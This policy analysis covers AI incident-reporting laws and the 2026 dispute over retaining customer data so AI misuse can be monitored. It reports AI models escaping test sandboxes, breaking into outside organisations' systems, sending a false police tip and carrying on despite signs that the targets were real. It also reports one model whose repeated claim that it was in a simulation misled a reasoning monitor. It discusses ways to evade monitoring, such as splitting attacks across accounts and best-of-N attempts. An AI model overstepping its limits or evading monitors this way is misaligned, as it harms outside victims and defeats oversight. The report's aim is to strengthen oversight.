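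New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, adopts California's definition but shortens the main deadline to 72 hours. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as mirroring those of New York and California.

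The federal position is less clear. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models under test had misused several outside websites, some run by government agencies. The White House's AI task force responded in a statement that disclosing such incidents was a national security obligation and not a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A week later the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance listing ten voluntary practices. A developer that does not disclose an incident may anger the White House, but neither the statement nor the guidance specifies a penalty or any other consequence.

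The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), whose title uses the administration's preferred term for advanced AI, has the broadest definition of an incident among the official regimes. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. An action that an attacker tricked the agent into taking counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition.

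| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses | Records | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | Providers, alerted by the businesses that use their systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | Excluded | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | National authorities |
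| EU duty for general-purpose models (since August 2025), with the code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Only as background to a serious incident | Incident documents, kept for at least five years | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk | No general rule on logs | State Office of Emergency Services |
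| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | California's definition | 72 hours | As in California | No general rule on logs | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US federal guidance (October 2026) | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls | None binding | Included | Tamper-resistant logs | NIST, the NSA and CISA |
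| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm | None | Included | None | The public |
| OECD monitor | Nobody, because it draws on news coverage | Harm that has happened | None | Excluded | None | The public |

California also accepts confidential reports from members of the public through the portal that developers use, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services.

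The reporting regimes that cover the most kinds of incidents are voluntary, while those that can fine a company cover far fewer. Legislators have a sensible reason for this, since a company should be able to tell in advance what it could be fined for not reporting. But narrow reporting rules can exclude the incidents that regulators most want to learn about, as California found within seven months.

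### How companies found the breaches of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising given the law's wording, because no deaths or injuries were reported, and a model that exploits a software flaw to leave a test environment has not necessarily deceived its developer.

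Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have covered a model's autonomous behaviour if the behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It might have applied to the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that a break-in at one company did not raise the risk of harm on the scale the bill was meant to address.

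OpenAI notified the EU authorities, possibly because the code has a category for cybersecurity breaches, although it might have done so anyway. GovAI points out that the EU's rules did not require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to share what it learned with other developers.

OpenAI's public disclosure nevertheless helped a competitor within days. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet when it should not have. Anthropic began the search on July 23, found worrying transcripts that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations. These involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 searched.

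The earliest of the three dated from April. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests had noticed. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review of the transcripts and network logs could have revealed the problem sooner.

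The AI agent used for this search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported on September 9 that the wider search had found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

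The incidents disclosed in October followed a similar course. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), a false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for about two months, and Anthropic told the police about it on October 7. A model also submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 more in August, and the department learned of them on October 8.

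| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September 9 |
| Earliest of the three other break-ins | April | By July 24 | From July 27 |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October 8 | October 8 |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | October 7 |

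For the break-ins and the tip, most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew what had happened. The January break-in went unnoticed in the logs for about seven months. The April one went unnoticed for about three, although staff found it in a day once they searched. A 15-day reporting deadline that starts on discovery would have made very little difference to either break-in.

Outsiders detected some of the activity. The UK's AI Security Institute reported one incident from its own testing of a Claude model. Separately, a public software library's automatic checks took about an hour to remove a malicious file that one model had uploaded. But removing a file does not reveal who uploaded it, and the library could not have reported an AI incident without knowing that an AI model was responsible.

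OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed damaging incidents, and California's law had not required OpenAI to do so. This counts against the strongest version of the free-rider argument, which predicts that companies will hide their failures. But these disclosures don't show that disclosure is usual, because nobody can count the incidents that companies found but did not disclose. Hugging Face, a prominent victim, might also have gone public if OpenAI had not.

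### What a quick search can miss

Logs of an AI agent's work are hard to interpret because they include the agent's own explanation of what it is doing. After the break-ins, Anthropic tested whether its monitoring tools would have caught them. Its newer live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught them. But a tool that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the tool treated that claim as true.

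Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In its July report, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had wrongly been told they had no internet access. Six weeks later it withdrew that judgement. It had rerun parts of the transcripts with stronger hints that the targets were real, and one model mostly carried on anyway. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whichever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. It blamed the earlier error partly on wanting to publish quickly.

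A single early report would have given a regulator the wrong explanation. The EU's regimes deal with this by accepting an incomplete first report and expecting more later. Under the code of practice, a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The federal definition of a control incident also avoids some of the argument over blame. Its notes mention agents that exploit a misconfiguration introduced by human error, so a developer could not exclude a break-in just because its staff had left the connection open.

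Anthropic has also voluntarily agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are free to share confidential information with it. This is much more access than any of the reporting laws routinely gives an outside investigator.

### From test runs to deployed systems

All these incidents arose in tests or in the company's own use, which in some ways makes them a poor guide to models that customers use. Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its released models because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It found that the classifiers on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main break-ins. That test used known cases chosen after the event, so it is weaker evidence about kinds of failure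 nobody has seen yet.

The tests were also an easier case than a deployed system because Anthropic owned the transcripts, which contained no customer secrets, and could search all of them. When a system is deployed, the customer may hold part of the record, or a contract may forbid the provider from keeping one. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident can be spread across cloud providers, developers and the businesses that build products on a model, so no single company sees all of them. Some harms are too diffuse to appear in any log and are discovered only when the people affected complain.

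It is also unclear who should do the monitoring. In May 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need work.

The legal regimes cover different stages of an AI system's life and fit together awkwardly. The EU's duties for high-risk systems largely begin when a system goes on the market, while the federal guidance is mainly about training and testing. California's law covers some activity inside the lab, because large developers must regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are very different from a report of a specific, recent incident, such as a model breaking into another company's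 systems.

None of these regimes does much about models that anyone can download. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads (cited in Matias and Zhang, 2026). The developer of such a model keeps no log of what happens on someone else's computer, and may be too small for laws that apply only above $500 million in revenue. Reports from victims may therefore be the only ones available. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent incident reporting that does not depend on frontier developers.

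### Reporting duties in hospitals and for automated vehicles

Other fields have required people to report incidents, with very uneven results. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published two studies of harm to Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65. Reviewers had searched the medical records of a sample of patients discharged in October 2008 for harm caused by the care itself, so their count did not depend on anyone having filed a report.

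The hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only 14% of these events. Staff had not thought most of the others were reportable. The second study covered reports to state governments. Out of every 100 harmful events nationally, about 60 happened in states with a reporting system, 12 met the state's requirements for a report, and hospitals reported one.

Of the 99 events not reported to the states, 40 happened in states without a reporting system and 48 fell outside the definition. Hospitals failed to report the remaining 11 even though the rules required it. The hospitals' internal systems had missed most of those 11, so the people responsible for telling the state probably didn't know about them. In this example, better compliance with the existing duty could have raised reporting from 1% to 12%. Raising it further would have required reporting systems in more states or a broader definition.

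Pennsylvania defines reportable events more broadly. Since 2004 its hospitals have had to report events whether or not they harmed anyone, and the law protects the reports from use in lawsuits. The state receives well over 200,000 reports a year, more than nine in ten of them about events without harm. This shows that a legal duty can produce large numbers of near-miss reports, at least when the law also protects those who file them. It does not establish that hospitals became safer, and there is no comparable count from before the law.

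Automated vehicles offer something closer to a before-and-after comparison. In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. Until then it had learned of crashes unevenly, from news stories, complaints and voluntary reports from manufacturers. In the five years before the order, it opened about 30 investigations into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance had played a part. In the first ten and a half months under the order, Tesla reported 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Companies reported another 130 crashes involving more fully automated vehicles.

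An investigation is a bigger step than a report, so the two Tesla figures are not directly comparable, and more cars had the technology by 2021. Still, an increase of this size is hard to explain without the order. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically. NHTSA warned against comparing manufacturers because one whose cars send no data may hear about a crash only if a customer complains.

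The main difference from the hospitals is probably that the order worked best where a machine had already recorded the event and the company could easily find it, whereas hospitals depended on busy staff to notice harm and decide that it counted. AI developers are more like Tesla, since their systems can log nearly everything. But in 2026 Anthropic was more like the hospitals, because it had the logs but for months nobody had identified what was in them.

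Mandatory reporting does not guarantee honest reports. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The company later paid $1.5 million to the regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine. Investigators could prove the omission because the car had recorded video.

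### GovAI's seven proposals and California's plans

GovAI published its policy brief in September 2026, between Anthropic's first disclosures and the federal guidance. It makes seven recommendations to legislators, most of which correspond to something that went wrong that year:

1. **Near misses.** Extend mandatory reporting to cover them. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, which caused serious concern but no reported injuries, would then be much more likely to qualify.
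2. **Training, testing and internal use.** Cover incidents at every stage, so that a developer does not escape the duty because the model has no customers yet.
3. **Independent investigation.** Require one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Anthropic's agreement with METR would become the rule instead of a favour.
4. **Attribution.** Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its developer. The organisations whose systems Claude entered could have asked Anthropic for an explanation months earlier if they had noticed the activity and known whose model it was.
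5. **Preservation of data.** Specify which records developers must keep.
6. **Safe harbours.** Test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. **Follow-up.** Require a plan to fix the fault, check that the company carries it out, and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

The fifth proposal is necessary, but the break-ins suggest that it isn't enough, since Anthropic had preserved its transcripts. A rule that developers must review high-risk test runs within, say, 30 days could have revealed the January break-in by early March, if the review was thorough. Such a rule would also remove an incentive not to search logs, because when the deadline runs from discovery, a company that searches diligently takes on more duties than one that doesn't.

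The third and seventh proposals address gaps in the EU's regime at the time OpenAI notified it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal notification to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge between developers, researchers and governments. A law can achieve notification without achieving that exchange. OpenAI's public post prompted Anthropic's search, whereas a confidential notice to Brussels would have done so only if an official had passed the warning on.

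California has moved in much the same direction. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them:

- Companies would have to report a wider range of safety incidents.
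- The state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now largely write for themselves.
- Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Developers would need a verified way to shut a model down, and the state could order them to use it in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

The legislature has not yet enacted these recommendations. They go well beyond reporting, but the other measures are connected to it. Independent testers who are present during training could find an incident that the company had overlooked or did not want to report, and a regulator with the power to stop a model needs to learn of problems quickly. If California widens its definition, New York will have to decide whether to do the same, because its law adopted the narrower one.

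### Objections to wider duties

The most practical objection to compulsory reporting is the volume of reports it could produce. The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. A cautious lawyer could read that to include many odd moments in a test run. The first pass of Anthropic's largest search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, of which seven recorded the serious break-ins. If a reporting duty covered even 1% of the flagged transcripts, regulators would receive 92,000 reports from one company. Sidhu and colleagues describe checking large numbers of alerts as a significant burden on developers, and a state emergency office has far fewer AI engineers than a frontier laboratory.

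Severity scores could make the volume of reports manageable. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set criteria for scoring incidents and near misses, and a law could require immediate reports of the most serious ones and a quarterly count of the rest. Pennsylvania manages its 200,000 reports a year partly because most are short and concern familiar problems, such as falls and medication errors. AI incidents don't have settled categories yet, so officials would have to read more of each report in the early years.

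Regulators can also ask for too much and later cut back. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and no longer requiring reports of some minor ones. The original order may have been excessive, or it may have been reasonable to start with broad requirements and narrow them once four years of data had given NHTSA a better idea of which reports it used.

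Security is a more serious concern for AI than for most fields. An incident report may describe a weakness that the victim has not repaired. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) omits the names of the organisations involved and much of the detail, both to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities and because they had asked Anthropic to withhold this information. The risk of exposing vulnerabilities is a good argument against immediate publication, but a much weaker one against a confidential report to an authority that can protect it. Anthropic itself briefed the White House and notified each agency.

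Companies that operate in several places also face overlapping rules. From January 2027, a developer will normally have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days to report the same incident in California. A serious cybersecurity breach may require a report within five days under the EU code and none in either state. California's law partly addresses the overlap by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as the state's, which developers could then follow to comply. There is currently no binding federal standard to designate.

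Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from citizens. The exact legal definition of a reportable incident then matters less, because an event it excludes can still reach the authorities by another route. This system would not have helped with the January break-in, because Anthropic did not know about it and no victim is known to have complained.

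## Monitoring how customers use AI models: the 2026 dispute over data retention

Anthropic could investigate the January break-in because it still had the transcripts. For customers that used Claude under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic would have had no transcripts to search. In June 2026 the company withdrew that option for its newest models, so customers had to accept data storage to use them. Less than three months later it gave many of the affected businesses a way to avoid this requirement. The June change is the closest AI counterpart to a contact-tracing programme that moves from opt-out to compulsory use.

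### Who had zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) was never the default. OpenAI normally keeps "abuse monitoring logs", which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Business customers can apply to have their content left out of these logs, and those that OpenAI approves become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

Anthropic also decided case by case. Its ZDR agreements mainly covered businesses that connected their own software to Claude or used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, through a company account. Even under these agreements, Anthropic could store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. It also kept the results of its safety classifiers, so it might know that a classifier had flagged a request without having the request itself.

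People with personal subscriptions had no such option. Anthropic already stored their conversations, so the June rule changed nothing for them.

### Misuse spread over many requests

Checking one request at a time works well if the request is plainly dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, on a harder case. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might have good reason to ask either question, or both, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

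Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If each variation in a best-of-N attack has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. The classifier results that Anthropic kept under ZDR could reveal a long run of blocked attempts, but they would not help with requests that no classifier had flagged.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that outside attackers had stolen business customers' credentials, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. AI agents can also misbehave during a long task, for instance by carrying on after the user has told them to stop. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one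 AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Attackers may also divide their work between accounts. If a provider can examine 80% of accounts and an attacker picks two at random, the provider can see both halves of the attack 64% of the time. This is the same p² rule as in contact tracing. But an attacker would prefer accounts that keep no records, so the true figure could be much lower, which is a good argument for a rule without exceptions.

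### The rule of June 9

Anthropic introduced the rule with Claude Fable 5, released to the public, and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for approved partners. Under the original terms, set out in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, prompts and outputs would be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The company argued that state espionage and large data-extortion campaigns can be detected only when its classifiers examine many requests together. In its launch announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, it added that the data would help it "identify and reduce false positives".

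The policy came with several safeguards:

- The approved reviewers could open a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing.
- Their software prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading the text, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they opened a conversation.
- Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days, unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.
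- Eligible organisations could add their own encryption keys and receive records of who had accessed their data.

Anthropic also promised not to train models on the data. These were fairly strong protections, but the company wrote them and can change them. Its help page now gives a flag for "potential harm", without the word "serious", as an example of when human review can occur, and it no longer mentions the ban on copying. The practice may not have changed, but the company's power to change its own protections is the weakness that Slovakia's Constitutional Court identified when it insisted that safeguards for phone data be in the statute itself.

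Customers could turn on storage only in the workspaces where they used Fable 5, and keep ZDR in other workspaces with older models. This made the rule milder, but it did not help a bank that wanted to use the newest model for its most sensitive work.

In a risk report quoted by Axios in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. A provider that requires data retention may lose customers to one that does not, while much of the benefit of stopping an attack goes to the people it would have harmed. Incident reporting has a similar free-rider problem.

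### What regulated customers objected to

Microsoft was one of the first large companies to hesitate. On June 10 Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the rule. Microsoft was offering Fable 5 to its own cloud customers at the same time. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, the concern was that an investigation of flagged material could expose confidential information to a rival company. Access logs and approved reviewers do little to reduce this risk, because the reviewers work for the rival.

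Banks, healthcare providers and law firms also had legal difficulties. Willing writes that they could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That is probably too sweeping, since the GDPR lets a company use a supplier to store personal data under a suitable contract. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more cautiously describes storage by the provider as "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR and the rules on health and financial records.

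Much of the difficulty was practical. Customers told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data meant notifying all their clients and updating contracts. Many also work under rules that restrict who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance that the customers' own staff have to review such material.

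Retained data could also be repurposed. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the research firm Forrester, warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. Anthropic's terms allow it to keep data for longer than 30 days if the law requires it. Singapore's police used a general legal power to obtain contact-tracing data, and stored prompts could attract similar demands.

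The objections concerned other people's information as well as the customers' own secrets. A hospital's prompts may describe patients, and a law firm's may describe clients. A business that refuses to let its prompts be stored may therefore be protecting people who didn't choose the AI provider, whereas someone who refuses a contact-tracing app is mostly protecting themselves.

### OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's change of course

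On August 19, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its frontier models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system that checks related interactions together without showing their content to OpenAI's staff.

A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the 30-day record in their own cloud accounts. Reuters' unnamed source said Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers. OpenAI's preview therefore probably did not prompt the design, though it may have affected when Anthropic announced it.

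Anthropic announced the system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1 and said that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until it was ready. Anthropic had consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

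The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in August that 30-day retention was "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests. A few weeks later, it was letting eligible customers go without retention for most of the autumn. Anthropic may have judged that well-known banks were unlikely to misuse the model and that a gap of a few months was tolerable. But it had also acknowledged that attackers steal such customers' credentials, which a bank's good reputation does not prevent. Singapore's sequence was better because it handed out tokens before its general entry rule took effect, while Anthropic imposed its rule before it had an alternative to offer.

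EFS entered public beta in November, Bonifacic (2026) reported on the 23rd in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

### How the two designs work

Both systems leave a record outside the provider's normal reach and send software to examine it.

| Step | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the prompts and answers | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer under ZDR; OpenAI in a separate option |
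| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer | The customer, including when OpenAI stores the data |
| What the automated check reads | A rolling window of traffic, across sessions and accounts | Related interactions |
| Who runs the check | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on the services they manage | OpenAI |
| What the customer receives | A "Safety Case" that describes the threat without quoting prompts or answers | The full alert |
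| What the provider's staff receive | No content; flags go to the customer | The category and severity of the alert, but no content |

Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's credentials and spreads Houze's questions over a week. Under the old ZDR terms, the provider checks each question, finds nothing wrong and discards it. Under the June rule, Anthropic's classifiers can connect the questions, and one of its reviewers may read them. Under EFS, the automated check connects the questions in the bank's storage and creates a Safety Case. The bank's security team then looks up the conversations and cancels the stolen credentials. With Private Safety Processing, the bank can do the same, but OpenAI also learns that the bank's account has produced a serious alert, and of what type.

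The provider's software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, so the customer's key does not hide the content from that software. The key does help keep the provider's staff out, and it should let the customer cut off access later. EFS therefore resembles a decentralised contact-tracing app in where the records are kept, but those apps did the matching on the user's own phone, while with EFS, software run by Anthropic or a cloud company reads everything in the window.

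The name "zero data retention" is slightly odd, because it refers to what the provider keeps, and the customer must still retain data. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), pointed out that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. Accounts differ on how long the customer must keep the data. Reuters' source said 30 days, while The Stack reported that customers could follow their own retention policies.

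The customer takes on new work along with the data and pays its cloud company for storage, though Anthropic does not charge for EFS itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers at regulated firms that they now have to staff the queue of alerts. A large bank already has people who do this, but a smaller firm might turn the system on and leave the alerts unread, much as Anthropic overlooked the January break-in for months.

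EFS also makes it harder for Anthropic to reduce false positives, which was one of its reasons for the June rule. Anthropic is not allowed to train its classifiers on the stored content, and its staff cannot read flagged conversations to check whether the flags were right. Health authorities with decentralised apps had the same difficulty finding out how well their warnings worked.

### When the customer is the attacker

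Sending the alert to the customer makes sense if the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee. The customer wants to stop them, and it can tell an attack from an authorised security test more easily than Anthropic can. If the attackers control the account, the alert only warns them that they have been detected.

OpenAI's design handles this case better. The category and severity do not reveal what the customer wrote, but OpenAI can use them to decide whether to act against the account. However, it must decide without seeing the evidence. An innocent customer that wants to appeal may have to choose between disclosing confidential prompts and losing access. A guilty customer can share only the conversations that look harmless, and OpenAI's staff would have no copy to compare them with. Gogia considered the architecture entirely workable and expected verification to be the hard part.

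Anthropic still has its real-time classifiers, and it may withdraw temporary ZDR in response to misuse. But those classifiers examine requests one at a time, and the company created the June rule because that was not enough. When it announced EFS, it did not say whether it would learn of a severe flag that a customer ignored, or what would happen if a customer deleted its records before the system checked them. Anthropic could narrow the gap by having the system send it the category and severity of any severe flag that a customer has not answered within a few days.

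The danger depends largely on who is eligible. A criminal group would struggle to pose as a global bank, and if it used a real bank's stolen credentials, the alert would go to the right people. But Anthropic is also letting certain products built on Claude extend ZDR to their own eligible business customers, and is working to widen that support. Anthropic is likely to know less about each company as more of them qualify through an intermediary.

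Neither announcement explains whether the checks can link the parts of an attack carried out through two unrelated customers' accounts. Under the June rule, the records Anthropic held directly were at least all with one company. If each customer keeps its own records and the software examines them separately, it could miss an attack that uses one firm's account for the first half and another's for the second. Secure multi-party computation could in principle compare the two sets of records without revealing either, but neither company has announced a plan to use it for this.

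### Who remains under the June rule

The exemption from Anthropic's data storage mainly benefits large organisations. PYMNTS reports that the June policy still applies to subscribers without enterprise plans and to businesses that had ZDR but have not received notice that they are eligible to use it with Fable. Eligible businesses may use temporary ZDR only for their own internal applications, unless they get it through a product Anthropic has approved.

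Regulated firms had a legal problem that most individuals don't have, and they also had more bargaining power. Anthropic's head of Americas, Kate Jensen, said the company had spent hundreds of hours designing a system around its business customers' needs. It is unlikely to do that for one person who asks Claude about an illness or a divorce, even though that person may care about privacy as much as a bank does.

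OpenAI's promise has conditions too. It reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after notifying that customer in writing. It can do this in two ways:

- **Private Retention.** OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Automated systems can check it, but staff may not read it unless the law requires them to.
- **Safety Retention.** If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers have flagged and have people review it.

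Full ZDR has one exception. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review. US law requires AI providers to report apparent material of this kind.

Safety Retention gives OpenAI much of what Anthropic wanted from the June rule, but only for customers OpenAI already has reason to worry about. That spares most customers, as South Korea's nightclub search would have spared most people if the phone masts had been more precise. However, OpenAI cannot read what a customer wrote before the suspicion arose unless the customer agrees to share it.

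There are no public figures on how much misuse either design catches, or on how many customers left Anthropic or stayed away because of the June rule. Sales of Fable 5 would be a poor guide to the rule's effect, because nobody could buy the model for a time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that a US government export directive forced it offline within three days of its release.

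Anthropic could answer part of the first question. From June 9 its classifiers could compare requests from customers that accepted the rule, except while Fable 5 was offline. Anthropic deletes most of that traffic after 30 days, but it can keep whatever its systems have flagged. It could count the attacks that its classifiers found only by comparing requests over time, and the false alarms those comparisons produced. Many such attacks would support compulsory storage, while only a few would suggest that customers had given up their privacy for little benefit.

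## How far the contact-tracing record applies to AI oversight

A contact-tracing app could record a meeting only if both people used it. An AI provider can record a conversation on its own, because both the prompt and the answer pass through its systems. The p² rule, which made low uptake so damaging for the apps, therefore doesn't apply to most AI monitoring. But people who misuse AI have a strong reason to avoid monitoring, and they can often do so by switching models.

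### Coverage when one company sees both sides

Some misuse is visible within a single session, such as a plain request for help with a weapon. A provider that monitors 28% of its traffic could detect up to 28% of such cases, whereas a contact-tracing app with 28% uptake could record only about 8% of contacts, because both people need the app. For this kind of misuse, a voluntary scheme misses only the sessions outside it, which weakens the case for mandatory monitoring.

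Partial monitoring catches a smaller share of attacks that can be recognised only across several sessions. If recognising an attack requires seeing all three of its sessions, and each session independently has an 80% chance of being monitored, the provider can detect 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of such attacks. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the checks detect every attack recognisable from the monitored traffic.

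| Share monitored, or app uptake | Contacts an app can record | Misuse visible in one session | Attacks that require all three sessions | Attacks that require any two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 8% | 28% | 2% | 19% |
| 80% | 64% | 80% | 51% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 86% | 99% |

The column for all three sessions is the strongest argument for compulsory storage, since going from 80% to full monitoring nearly doubles the number of attacks a provider can detect. But it is also close to a worst case. Sessions in the same account usually have the same storage setting, so a provider sees either all of them or none, and its chance of seeing all of them is 80%. Investigators also may not need every session. If an attack takes ten sessions and any three would reveal it, 80% monitoring would almost never miss it. The worst case requires a short attack that someone has deliberately split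 between unrelated accounts. If the attacker used two companies' models, compulsory storage at one company wouldn't help much either, unless the companies compared records.

"Monitored" also has to mean that the checks were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months, according to a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Counting all of the company's traffic as screened would have overstated its coverage.

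### Misusers who choose to be outside

Suppose that 20% of ordinary use is unmonitored. The odds that an ordinary user is outside the system are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. If misusers' odds are five times as high, they are 1.25, so about 56% of misusers (1.25 ÷ 2.25) are outside. If each misuser does about the same amount of harm, a provider that monitors 80% of ordinary use could see only about 44% of misuse.

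The factor of five is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Ordinary use that is unmonitored | Misuse outside, if misusers' odds are one-fifth as high | Same odds | Five times | Twenty times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 56% | 83% |
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 21% | 51% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

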